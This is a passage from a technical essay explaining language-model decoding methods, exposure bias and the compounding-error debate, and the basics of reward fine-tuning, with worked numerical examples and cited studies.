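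A higher temperature lets the student escape loops, but the right step still has too little probability. In the experiments, raising the temperature removed most loops, though the students' responses stayed much longer than the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Most providers of such models rely on it by telling users to avoid very low temperatures.

### Drawing a response at random

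The simplest alternative to search is to sample each token from the model's unmodified next-token distribution. Over many runs, this reproduces the model's distribution over whole responses.

In longer texts, plain sampling is likely to pick tokens from what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens whose probabilities are each tiny but add up. If unsuitable tokens hold 0.5% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the model has to continue from it. When Holtzman and colleagues used plain sampling with GPT-2, the unicorn story turned into an incoherent interview about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

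Temperature reshapes each next-token distribution before the draw. With temperature $\tau$, the probability of token $v$ becomes

$$\frac{q(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w}q(w\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the procedure becomes greedy. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. On the bridge question, the squares for "In" and "Unknown" are 0.36 and 0.16, so "In" rises from 0.60 to 0.692. The probabilities of the years change from 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250 to 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18. "In 1931" therefore has probability 0.692 × 0.50 = 0.346 and overtakes "Unknown", which was the most likely response at 0.40 but falls to 0.308 at the lower temperature. A low temperature also reduces variety, but it still leaves every token in the tail with some probability.

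Truncation removes the tail altogether. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from them. No single $k$ suits every position. After "The capital of France is", a $k$ of 40 keeps dozens of poor tokens and makes each slightly more likely than before. After "She bought a", the same $k$ may exclude hundreds of good ones.

Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, varies the number of tokens it keeps. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The set is small when a few tokens have most of the probability and large when the probability is spread over many. However, a token outside the set may still be fairly likely. At $p=0.5$, "In" reaches the threshold on its own with a probability of 0.60, so top-p removes "Unknown" and with it the most likely response.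 Top-p keeps "Unknown" only when $p$ is above 0.6.

Min-p sampling sets its cutoff relative to the probability of the most likely token. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as likely as the top one. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced it mainly for high temperatures, where the distribution is flatter and top-p therefore admits many unlikely tokens. Min-p also removes "Unknown" if the setting is above two thirds, but that is far stricter than anyone would normally choose.

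| Procedure | "Unknown" | "In 1931" | "In 1932" (true) | "In 1933" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, or min-p at 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, two beams | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.346 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.449 | 0.206 | 0.184 | 0.160 |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p=0.5$ | 0 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0 |

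Truncation, or discarding tokens below a probability threshold, has a theoretical justification. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that it can ensure every token drawn has a nonzero probability in real text. Roughly, if a model never overestimates a token's probability by more than a certain amount, any token it gives a probability above that amount must be possible in real text. Truncation can still discard possible tokens that fall below the threshold.

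The evidence for choosing one truncation rule over another is weaker. *Turning Up the Heat* claims that min-p consistently beats other samplers on quality and diversity, based partly on human ratings. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalysed those ratings, comparing min-p with plain and top-p sampling separately at each temperature, in the setting meant to favour diversity. The samplers scored about the same, and the data did not support a consistent advantage for min-p. The original analysis pooled all the settings into one test, which can detect a better average but not an advantage in every setting. Min-p may still be a reasonable choice at high temperatures, but those ratings don't establish that it is the best in general.

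### The power distribution

It is natural to suppose that temperature 0.5 squares the probability of each response. It squares the probability of each token, which is a different thing. To sharpen whole responses, one has to raise each response's probability to a power $\alpha$ and rescale once over all of them. The result is the power distribution:

$$q_{\text{pow}}(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}q(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}.$$

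With $\alpha=2$, the squared probabilities of the four responses to the bridge question are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0225, which sum to 0.285. Dividing by that sum gives 0.561 for "Unknown", 0.219 for "In 1931", 0.140 for "In 1932" and 0.079 for "In 1933". The probability of "Unknown" rises from 0.4 to 0.561, whereas temperature 0.5 lowered it.

The normalisers, the sums that each procedure divides by, explain the difference. Sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ divides at every step by a sum $Z_t$ that depends on the text so far. Multiplying the steps together gives

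$$q_{\text{temp}}(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})^{\alpha}}{Z_t(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}=\frac{q(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_{t}Z_t(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}.$$

The numerator is the same as in the power distribution. The power distribution's denominator $Z$ is the same for every response, but the product of the $Z_t$ can vary between responses. The two distributions agree only if that product is constant.

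On the bridge question, sampling at temperature 0.5 does not reproduce the power distribution. The first step divides every response's squared probability by 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. After "Unknown" only the end marker can follow, so the next normaliser is 1. After "In" it is 0.417² + 0.333² + 0.250² = 0.347. The total divisor is 0.52 for "Unknown" but only 0.52 × 0.347 = 0.181 for each year, so each year's odds relative to "Unknown" are 2.88 times what they are under the power distribution. No other temperature works, because only 0.5 gives the right odds between 1931 and 1932. Zenn and Geiping (2026) state in *When are likely answers right?* that, in general, no single temperature reproduces the power distribution unless the local normalisers are identical across all possible continuations.

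*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves the same result one token at a time. Under the power distribution, the weight of "In" is a sum of powers, 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.125. Under temperature sampling, it is the power of a sum, (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15)² = 0.36. "Unknown" has weight 0.16 under both, so it beats "In" under the power distribution but loses to it under temperature sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying a token's temperature weight by a factor for its possible continuations always gives its power weight. That factor is 0.347 for "In" and 1 for "Unknown".

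Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (the same main title as Karan and Du's paper), note that the power distribution and the distribution produced by temperature sampling can be arbitrarily far apart, even for texts of two tokens. For example, suppose a model responds "Unknown" with probability 1% and starts with "In" with probability 99%, followed by one of a million equally likely endings. With $\alpha=2$, temperature sampling produces "Unknown" about once in 10,000 tries, while the power distribution produces it 99% of the time. The power distribution thus has a weaker form of the likeliest-text problem, since it also favours a response with one wording over an answer that can be worded in many ways.

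Drawing from it exactly would require computing $Z$, a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which takes a draft response, picks a random position and regenerates everything from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so $Z$ cancels. On the bridge question, if the model itself generates the new versions, a move from "In 1931" to "Unknown" would always be accepted, and the reverse move would be accepted 62.5% of the time (0.25/0.40). In their experiments, the method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues instead estimate the continuation factor from short trial runs and report cutting the delay more than tenfold.

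Karan and Du present power sampling as a rival to reward fine-tuning. That comparison is a separate dispute, but power sampling did well as a decoding procedure. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with plain sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. Lowering the temperature therefore achieved more than three quarters of the gain without extra computation.

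### Probable and correct responses

Results like these suggest that more probable responses are more often right, and a formula that Zenn and Geiping derive gives the condition exactly. As $\alpha$ increases, the average of any property $f$ of the responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_{\text{pow}}}[f(y)]=\operatorname{Cov}_{q_{\text{pow}}}\big(f(y),\log q(y\mid x)\big).$$

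If $f$ is 1 for correct responses and 0 for the others, sharpening raises accuracy only when correct responses have above-average log-probability. On the bridge question, the average log-probability is −1.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. The true answer has a lower probability, 0.20, so sharpening makes it less likely.

Zenn and Geiping then tested eight decoding methods on Qwen and Olmo models with six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more accurate, especially in mathematics. Much of this may only reflect that models are surer of easy questions. The pattern did not hold for the choice of decoding procedure. Changing a method's settings almost always changed how probable the responses were, but accuracy moved in the opposite direction about as often as in the same one. Among several responses to a single question, probability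 did not consistently predict which were right.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports a similar result for beam search. Going from one beam to four left a Qwen model's accuracy unchanged but lowered a Llama model's by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. All three became more accurate when a separate reward model, instead of the model's own probabilities, scored the candidates. Searching harder for likely text is probably not worthwhile without evidence that likely answers are good ones on that task.

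### What temperature 0 does not do

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to find out what a model "really" thinks, though many people use it for that. On the bridge question it produces "In 1931" every time, which is neither the true answer nor the likeliest response, and it hides the 75% of the model's probability that goes to other responses. The output also depends on incidental wording. Suppose all the texts had used "1931" in place of "In 1931", and likewise for the other years. The four responses would have the same probabilities as before, but the likeliest first token would now be "Unknown", at 0.40 against 0.25 for "1931", so greedy decoding would produce "Unknown".

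A better way to see how the model divides its probability is to sample many responses to the same question at temperature 1 with truncation off, and to count responses that mean the same thing together. This shows only a distribution over responses, which may or may not amount to a belief.

Contrary to another common belief, temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable output. Greedy decoding involves no chance in theory, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying results at temperature 0. The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The usual explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but a typical run of a model usually contains no operation of the kind this explanation requires (quoted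 in Willison, 2025).

Batch size matters because it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and computers round as they add. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Such differences are harmless when one token is much more probable than the others, as "In" is on the bridge question. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the text then continues from a different word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that batch size and the number and version of graphics processors could all change responses significantly. Reasoning models were especially prone to this, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer.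 Fixing the seed of the random number generator doesn't help, because the seed controls the draws and not the probabilities.

Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size solves the problem but runs more slowly. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it produced the same completion every time, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. On an ordinary service, an evaluation is more informative if it reports the spread across several runs instead of the result of a single run at temperature 0.

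### Forced formats and faster decoding

Programs that read a model's output often need it in a fixed format, such as a table row or one of a few permitted labels. A common method excludes every token that could not lead to a valid output at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This guarantees the format but can distort the probabilities of whole outputs, because the method rescales each step separately.

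Suppose a form accepts only "Unknown" and "In 1933". Among the texts that give one of these two responses, 0.15/0.55, or 27%, say "In 1933". Step-by-step filtering produces "In 1933" 60% of the time, because "In" and "Unknown" are both valid first tokens, so "In" keeps its probability of 0.60, and 1933 is then the only year allowed. This error is easy to mistake for something the model learned. Sampling freely and throwing away the invalid responses would give the correct 27%, but 45% of the samples would be discarded. If the form accepts only years, even a perfect method will return a year when the most likely response was "Unknown".

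Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the output distribution. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then computes its probabilities for all of them in one pass. If the draft model gives token $v$ probability $r(v)$ and the large model gives it $q(v)$, the procedure accepts a drafted $v$ with probability $\min(1,q(v)/r(v))$. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0,q(v)-r(v))$. The procedure therefore outputs $v$ by acceptance with probability $\min(r(v),q(v))$ and by replacement with probability $\max(0,q(v)-r(v))$, which add up to $q(v)$.

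Suppose the draft model gives "In" a probability of 0.80 and "Unknown" 0.20, while the large model gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The procedure always accepts a drafted "Unknown" and accepts a drafted "In" three times in four, so "In" ends up with 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. It replaces each rejected "In" with "Unknown", which adds 0.20 and raises "Unknown" to 0.40. A bad draft model slows generation because the procedure rejects more of its tokens, but it doesn't change the output probabilities. Rounding can still cause small differences, and a system that gains speed by accepting more drafted tokens than this rule allows no longer guarantees the large model's probabilities.

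## Training on given text, generating from the model's own

When a language model generates text, it predicts each token from a context that includes its own earlier output, whichever decoding procedure picked those tokens. Pretraining instead uses teacher forcing, in which the model always predicts the next token from the true preceding text, so it is never trained to continue from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

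Two different failures can follow. During generation, a mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one mistake may lead to more. During training, the true text may reveal so much that the model never learns to make the hard predictions. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that a model can have either failure without the other. If a model usually predicts well and occasionally slips, a program that checks its output and backtracks may correct the response, but backtracking only gives more guesses to a model that never learned how to find the right step.

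### The argument that errors must compound

The best-known argument about generation comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Slides for a Harvard talk by LeCun (2024) declare that autoregressive language models, which generate text one token after another, "are doomed". Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the response outside the set of correct answers. A response of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

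$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e=0.01$, a 200-token response is correct with probability 0.13, and a 1,000-token response with probability 0.00004. The slides say this can't be fixed without a major redesign. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the claim in September 2025.

The formula follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is about whether those assumptions hold. One is that every token has the same chance of being an error, whatever came before it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Some versions also assume a single correct response. Bachmann and Nagarajan's restatement counts any departure from one reference text as an error, which would make "It opened in 1932" a wrong answer to the bridge question.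 LeCun's slides avoid this by allowing a set of correct answers. Finally, the formula assumes that a response cannot recover from an error.

A model might answer the bridge question with "In 1931. Sorry, that should be 1932." If this counts as correct, the token "1931" did not take the response outside the correct set, and $e$ covers only the mistakes the model doesn't correct. If it doesn't count, $e$ covers every mistake, and the formula gives the probability of a text with no mistakes. Both definitions are consistent, but the argument fails if someone measures $e$ as the rate of all mistakes and then concludes that the response can't end up correct.

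Recent papers still assume that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model can't take back a token and therefore can't undo an early error by itself. But a model can retract a statement in later text without deleting it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decay bound by assuming that errors only accumulate, which rules out repair. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives a counterexample in which a model writes out its reasoning, reaches a wrong answer, revises it and finishes with the right one. The probability of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer.

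### How much repair changes

A small model with two states shows how much depends on this. At each token, a text that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01, and a text that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 0.2. Let $s$ be the long-run share of tokens at which the text is in error. In the long run, texts must go wrong as often as they recover, so

$$0.01\,(1-s)=0.2\,s, \qquad s=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.2}=\frac{0.01}{0.21}\approx 0.048.$$

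The text is in error about 5% of the time, however long it gets. If it starts on track, its probability of being in error at token $n$ is $0.048\,(1-0.79^n)$, which is close to its limit after 20 tokens.

| For a text of 200 tokens | No repair | Repair chance of 0.2 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that no error ever occurs | 13% | 13% |
| Probability that the text is in error at the last token | 87% | 5% |
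| Average number of tokens spent in error | 114 | 9 |

Repair doesn't change the first row. The compounding formula applies in full if a single slip ruins the result, as when an agent deletes the wrong files, but it can greatly overestimate the chance of failure if only the final answer matters.

Real tasks probably contain both recoverable and fatal mistakes. Suppose one slip in a hundred is fatal and the rest behave as before. A text of 200 tokens then avoids a fatal slip about 98% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens does so only about 39% of the time. The chance of avoiding a fatal slip still decays exponentially with length, but about a hundred times more slowly than if every slip were fatal. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) concludes, rightly it seems, that the algebra is correct and that researchers should test whether a model with recoverable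 errors fits real systems better.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of equal risk instead. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

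If 18 of 200 tokens are key, each with a 1% risk of error, and the others carry no risk, the response is correct 83% of the time, compared with 13% if all 200 carried that risk. However, if key tokens remain 9% of the text, a 2,000-token response has 180 of them and is correct only 16% of the time, so accuracy still decays exponentially with length. The title's claim holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

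They also cite majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, a gain they consider incompatible with uniform compounding.

Even if only 13% of the responses are right, the right answer wins the vote as long as the wrong responses disagree with one another.

### What training does and doesn't control

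In the two-state model, exposure bias concerns the probability of recovering from a mistake. Teacher forcing directly trains the probability of slipping from a correct beginning, which was 0.01 above. It trains the probability of recovery only indirectly, through mistakes and corrections in the training text, and these may not resemble the model's own mistakes.

A low enough loss would make this harmless. The KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, and a standard result (Pinsker's inequality) limits how far the model's text can then differ from real text:

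$$\max_{A}\,\big|p(A)-q(A)\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $A$ is any set of responses, such as those that contain an uncorrected error. If the divergence is 0.0001 nats per token, it comes to 0.02 over 200 tokens, and no such probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Exposure bias therefore requires an imperfect model, but over a long text even small imperfections leave room for it.

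### Evidence from long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which has 32 billion weights, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

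The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically count again. To find the cause, they rewrote the history the model saw. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was one cause. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

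This is evidence for exposure bias, and it makes the constant $e$ look optimistic for such models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the failure rate at step $t$ as roughly $\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the rate without earlier errors and $c$ is the influence of those errors. If both are 0.01, the failure rate rises from 1% at the first step to 7% at step 200. These values are illustrative, because the paper doesn't fit the formula to data.

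Unlike ordinary models, Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. Removing the earlier history also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first. Telling models to check their answers did not solve the problem.

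Writing out the reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If no errors were repaired, GPT-5's result would imply about one error per 10,000 additions. The task is artificial, though, and addition allows shortcuts that a chain of dependent decisions would not.

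METR measures longer and more realistic work, mainly in software. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need rather than by tokens. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

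These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed one-in-a-hundred chance of fatal error. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens per task and succeeds half the time, the rate of fatal errors must be about seven in a million. We can't tell from the horizons whether models make so few mistakes or repair most of them. The horizons are also consistent with the compounding formula, which gives a horizon of about $0.69/e$ tokens. Halving $e$ doubles the horizon, so, as Sinha and colleagues point out, ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. The record is, however, evidence against the claim that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign.

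### A task that teacher forcing fails to teach

The compounding argument assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task, path-finding on a "path-star" graph, where training doesn't produce one. Several paths lead outward from a central node, and the model has to write the one path that ends at a given goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the central node and the goal.

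Suppose the centre is node 7, one path runs 7 → 3 → 9 → 4, and the other runs 7 → 8 → 2 → 5. If the goal is 5, the correct response is "7, 8, 2, 5". It is easiest to find by working backwards: 2 leads to 5, 8 leads to 2, and 7 leads to 8.

Under teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the response without working backwards. When it has to predict 2, the correct 8 is already in its input, so it only has to find the connection that starts at 8. It can get 5 after 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The lookup fails only for the first step away from the centre, because several connections start there.

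Once the model has learned the lookup, the later tokens have almost no loss left and so provide almost no training signal. Losses on later tokens can train earlier computation, but only while those tokens are hard to predict without it. Now only the loss on the first step can train the backward search, and it gives no partial credit. A search that gets four of five backward steps right ends up at the wrong node, just like one that gets none right. If there are 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations helps, and the loss doesn't indicate which others are close. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning takes exponential time under assumptions of this kind.

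They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks fitted nearly all of their training sets perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ paths their accuracy was close to $1/d$, the same as guessing the first step. The table gives the percentage accuracy of GPT-2 Large, which had already had ordinary pretraining. Path lengths include the centre.

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Path written in reverse | No prefix revealed |
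|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Reversing the response makes every step a simple lookup, because only one connection leads into each node on the way back. The network can evidently represent and learn the solution. In the last column, dummy tokens replace the true prefix during training, so the model must predict the whole path from the prompt alone. This removes the cheat, and the network learned the task almost perfectly on three of the five graph shapes, but it couldn't fit the training data on the other two. Smaller networks trained from scratch mostly failed in this setting.

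Other tests confirm the diagnosis. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first step, accuracy stayed high even on paths of 40 nodes, so compounding errors were not the problem. GPT-2 Large trained on the first step alone also did no better than guessing, which indicates that the step is hard to learn without the rest of the path to guide it.

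A low average loss can hide this failure. With two paths of 20 nodes each, a model that guesses the first step and gets everything else right predicts 97.5% of the tokens correctly but fails half of the problems.

Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text. They conjecture that it affects stories with a planned twist, because a model trained with the backstory revealed can easily predict the resolution without learning to plan, but they didn't test this. Evidence that some models plan a rhyme ahead shows that ordinary training doesn't always prevent planning. Still, the path-star task shows that teacher forcing can fail to find the solution even when the distribution is simple and the network is large enough.

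### Writing out the working

The most direct way to fix the training failure is to add the missing steps to the training text. If the response on the small graph began with "5, 2, 8, 7" and then gave the path forwards, every token would be easy to learn. Reasoning models do something similar when they write out their working before they answer.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that teacher forcing is close to optimal when the training examples contain all of the working. For a network with $L$ layers and $W$ weights, a prompt of $T$ tokens and $T'$ generated tokens, the number of examples it needs for a given error rate grows no faster than

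$$L\,W\log\big((T+T')\,W\big).$$

For a network with a billion weights, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 raises this by only about 18%. The error rate here is for the final answer, after the model has generated every step itself, so in this setting errors need not compound with length. But the theorem assumes that some network of the given size produces the working without error, and that training finds a network that fits every example. It covers how many examples training needs but not how hard it is to find the right weights, which is where the path-star models fail.

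### Rearranging the text or predicting more of it

Complete working is not always available. A novel, for example, doesn't come with its author's plan. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead copy a piece of the later text to an earlier point, between special markers, and train on a mixture of altered and unaltered texts. The network and the teacher-forced loss stay essentially the same. In the path-star task, they insert some later nodes before the first step, so the model has to work out part of the route before it can use the lookup.

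On graphs whose paths had five nodes, accuracy rose from 50% with 2 paths, 20% with 5 and 5% with 20 to 100% in all three cases, even when the model generated the path without first writing an inserted goal. With two paths of 10 nodes, accuracy stayed near 50% in ordinary generation but reached 91% when the model first wrote a goal of its own. The method also helped on a graph algorithm that requires backtracking, raising accuracy on the largest problems from 27% to 48%. It addresses the training failure, and its gains suggest that the order in which text reveals information matters more than the next-token loss itself.

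Multi-token prediction addresses the same failure by training the model to predict several future tokens at once. Training without a revealed prefix is an extreme form of multi-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that training this way also helped a small network learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, though reversing the digits of the answer helped more. The extra outputs in DeepSeek's models predict only a little further ahead, so the path-star results don't show that they bring the same benefit.

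Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, extend the case to open-ended tasks. They start from the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but a writer has to think of it before choosing spies and shoes. In their simplest version of this problem, a model learns a network of parents and children and has to produce new triplets in which two children come before the parent they share. They measure the fraction of outputs that are valid, distinct and absent from the training data.

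On four tasks of this kind, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights scored higher with multi-token training than with next-token training, and it copied less from its training data. The model still learned the tasks with next-token training, but less well, so this failure is milder than the path-star failure. However, rearranging the training data would be less likely to help with some of these tasks, because they have no order that suits next-token prediction. Putting the parent first would make the triplets easy, but another task requires three nodes that are all connected to one another, and no node is a natural place to start.

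### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps, need not write from left to right. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, they too produced more varied and original outputs than models trained on next-token prediction. They might avoid the path-star trap because a random mask sometimes hides only the first step, sometimes the first two, and sometimes the whole path. The model therefore trains on the backward search in stages of increasing difficulty, and when it generates, it can start by filling in the step next to the goal.

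That reasoning concerns the training failure, and diffusion doesn't by itself remove exposure bias. The model trains on partly masked real text but later has to fill gaps around tokens it chose itself. In common versions, a token stays fixed once filled in, so a wrong choice can cause errors in the rest of the text, much as in left-to-right generation. Versions that can mask a doubtful token again can correct mistakes, but the model still has to identify which token is wrong.

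### Training on the model's own output

Developers can make models better at continuing from their own mistakes by including those mistakes in training. The oldest method, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the true preceding tokens with tokens the model has drawn, while keeping the original targets. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, explain that it never became common for large models because switching between generation and training at every step wastes computing time, and because the targets may no longer fit the altered text. On the bridge question, for example, the method could replace "In" with "Unknown" and train the model to write "1932" after it.

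Cen and colleagues reduce the computation needed by generating the replacements in batches between rounds of training and replacing only about a fifth of the tokens. In their other method, which addresses the mismatched targets, the model first generates a response without the reference answer. The reference answer is then added to its input, and the model predicts the token at each position again, given the response so far. Training uses only the positions where the two choices differ. In one example, the model calculated 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000. With the reference answer available, it predicted a 2 in place of the second 4, and training made that 2 more likely after the model's own working.

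Both methods improved on ordinary supervised fine-tuning across summarisation, general questions and mathematics. Like on-policy reward training, they address the generation failure by exposing the model to text it wrote itself. None of these approaches offers an obvious way out of the path-star trap. A model that guesses the first step will be trained on many of its own wrong guesses, but learning that a guess was wrong doesn't teach it to search backwards from the goal.

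## What a reward does to the distribution

Reward fine-tuning also trains a model on text it has written, but it needs only a score for each finished response, not a target for each token. In each round, the model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and the optimiser makes those with high scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round, so the training text changes as the model does.

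REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for the update. It takes the gradient that supervised fine-tuning would use to imitate the sampled response and multiplies it by the response's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline such as the average score. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The score is used only in this multiplier and is not part of the model's input, though that doesn't settle whether such training can produce a model that seeks reward.

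Suppose a checker gives a score of 1 to "In 1932" and 0 to the other responses to the bridge question. The average score is 0.20, so "In 1932" has an advantage of 0.8 and the others have an advantage of −0.2. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so the update raises the probability of "In" when the model has sampled "In 1932" and lowers it when the model has sampled "In 1931" or "In 1933". Averaged over many samples, the upward weight is 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the downward weight is 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08. "In" becomes more likely, even though two thirds of the responses that begin with it are wrong.

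### Scores from people and scores from programs

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts in all. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, its loss is

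$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. The difference between two scores is then the logarithm of the odds that a contractor prefers one response to the other. If 80% of contractors preferred "In 1931" to "Unknown", the difference would be log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

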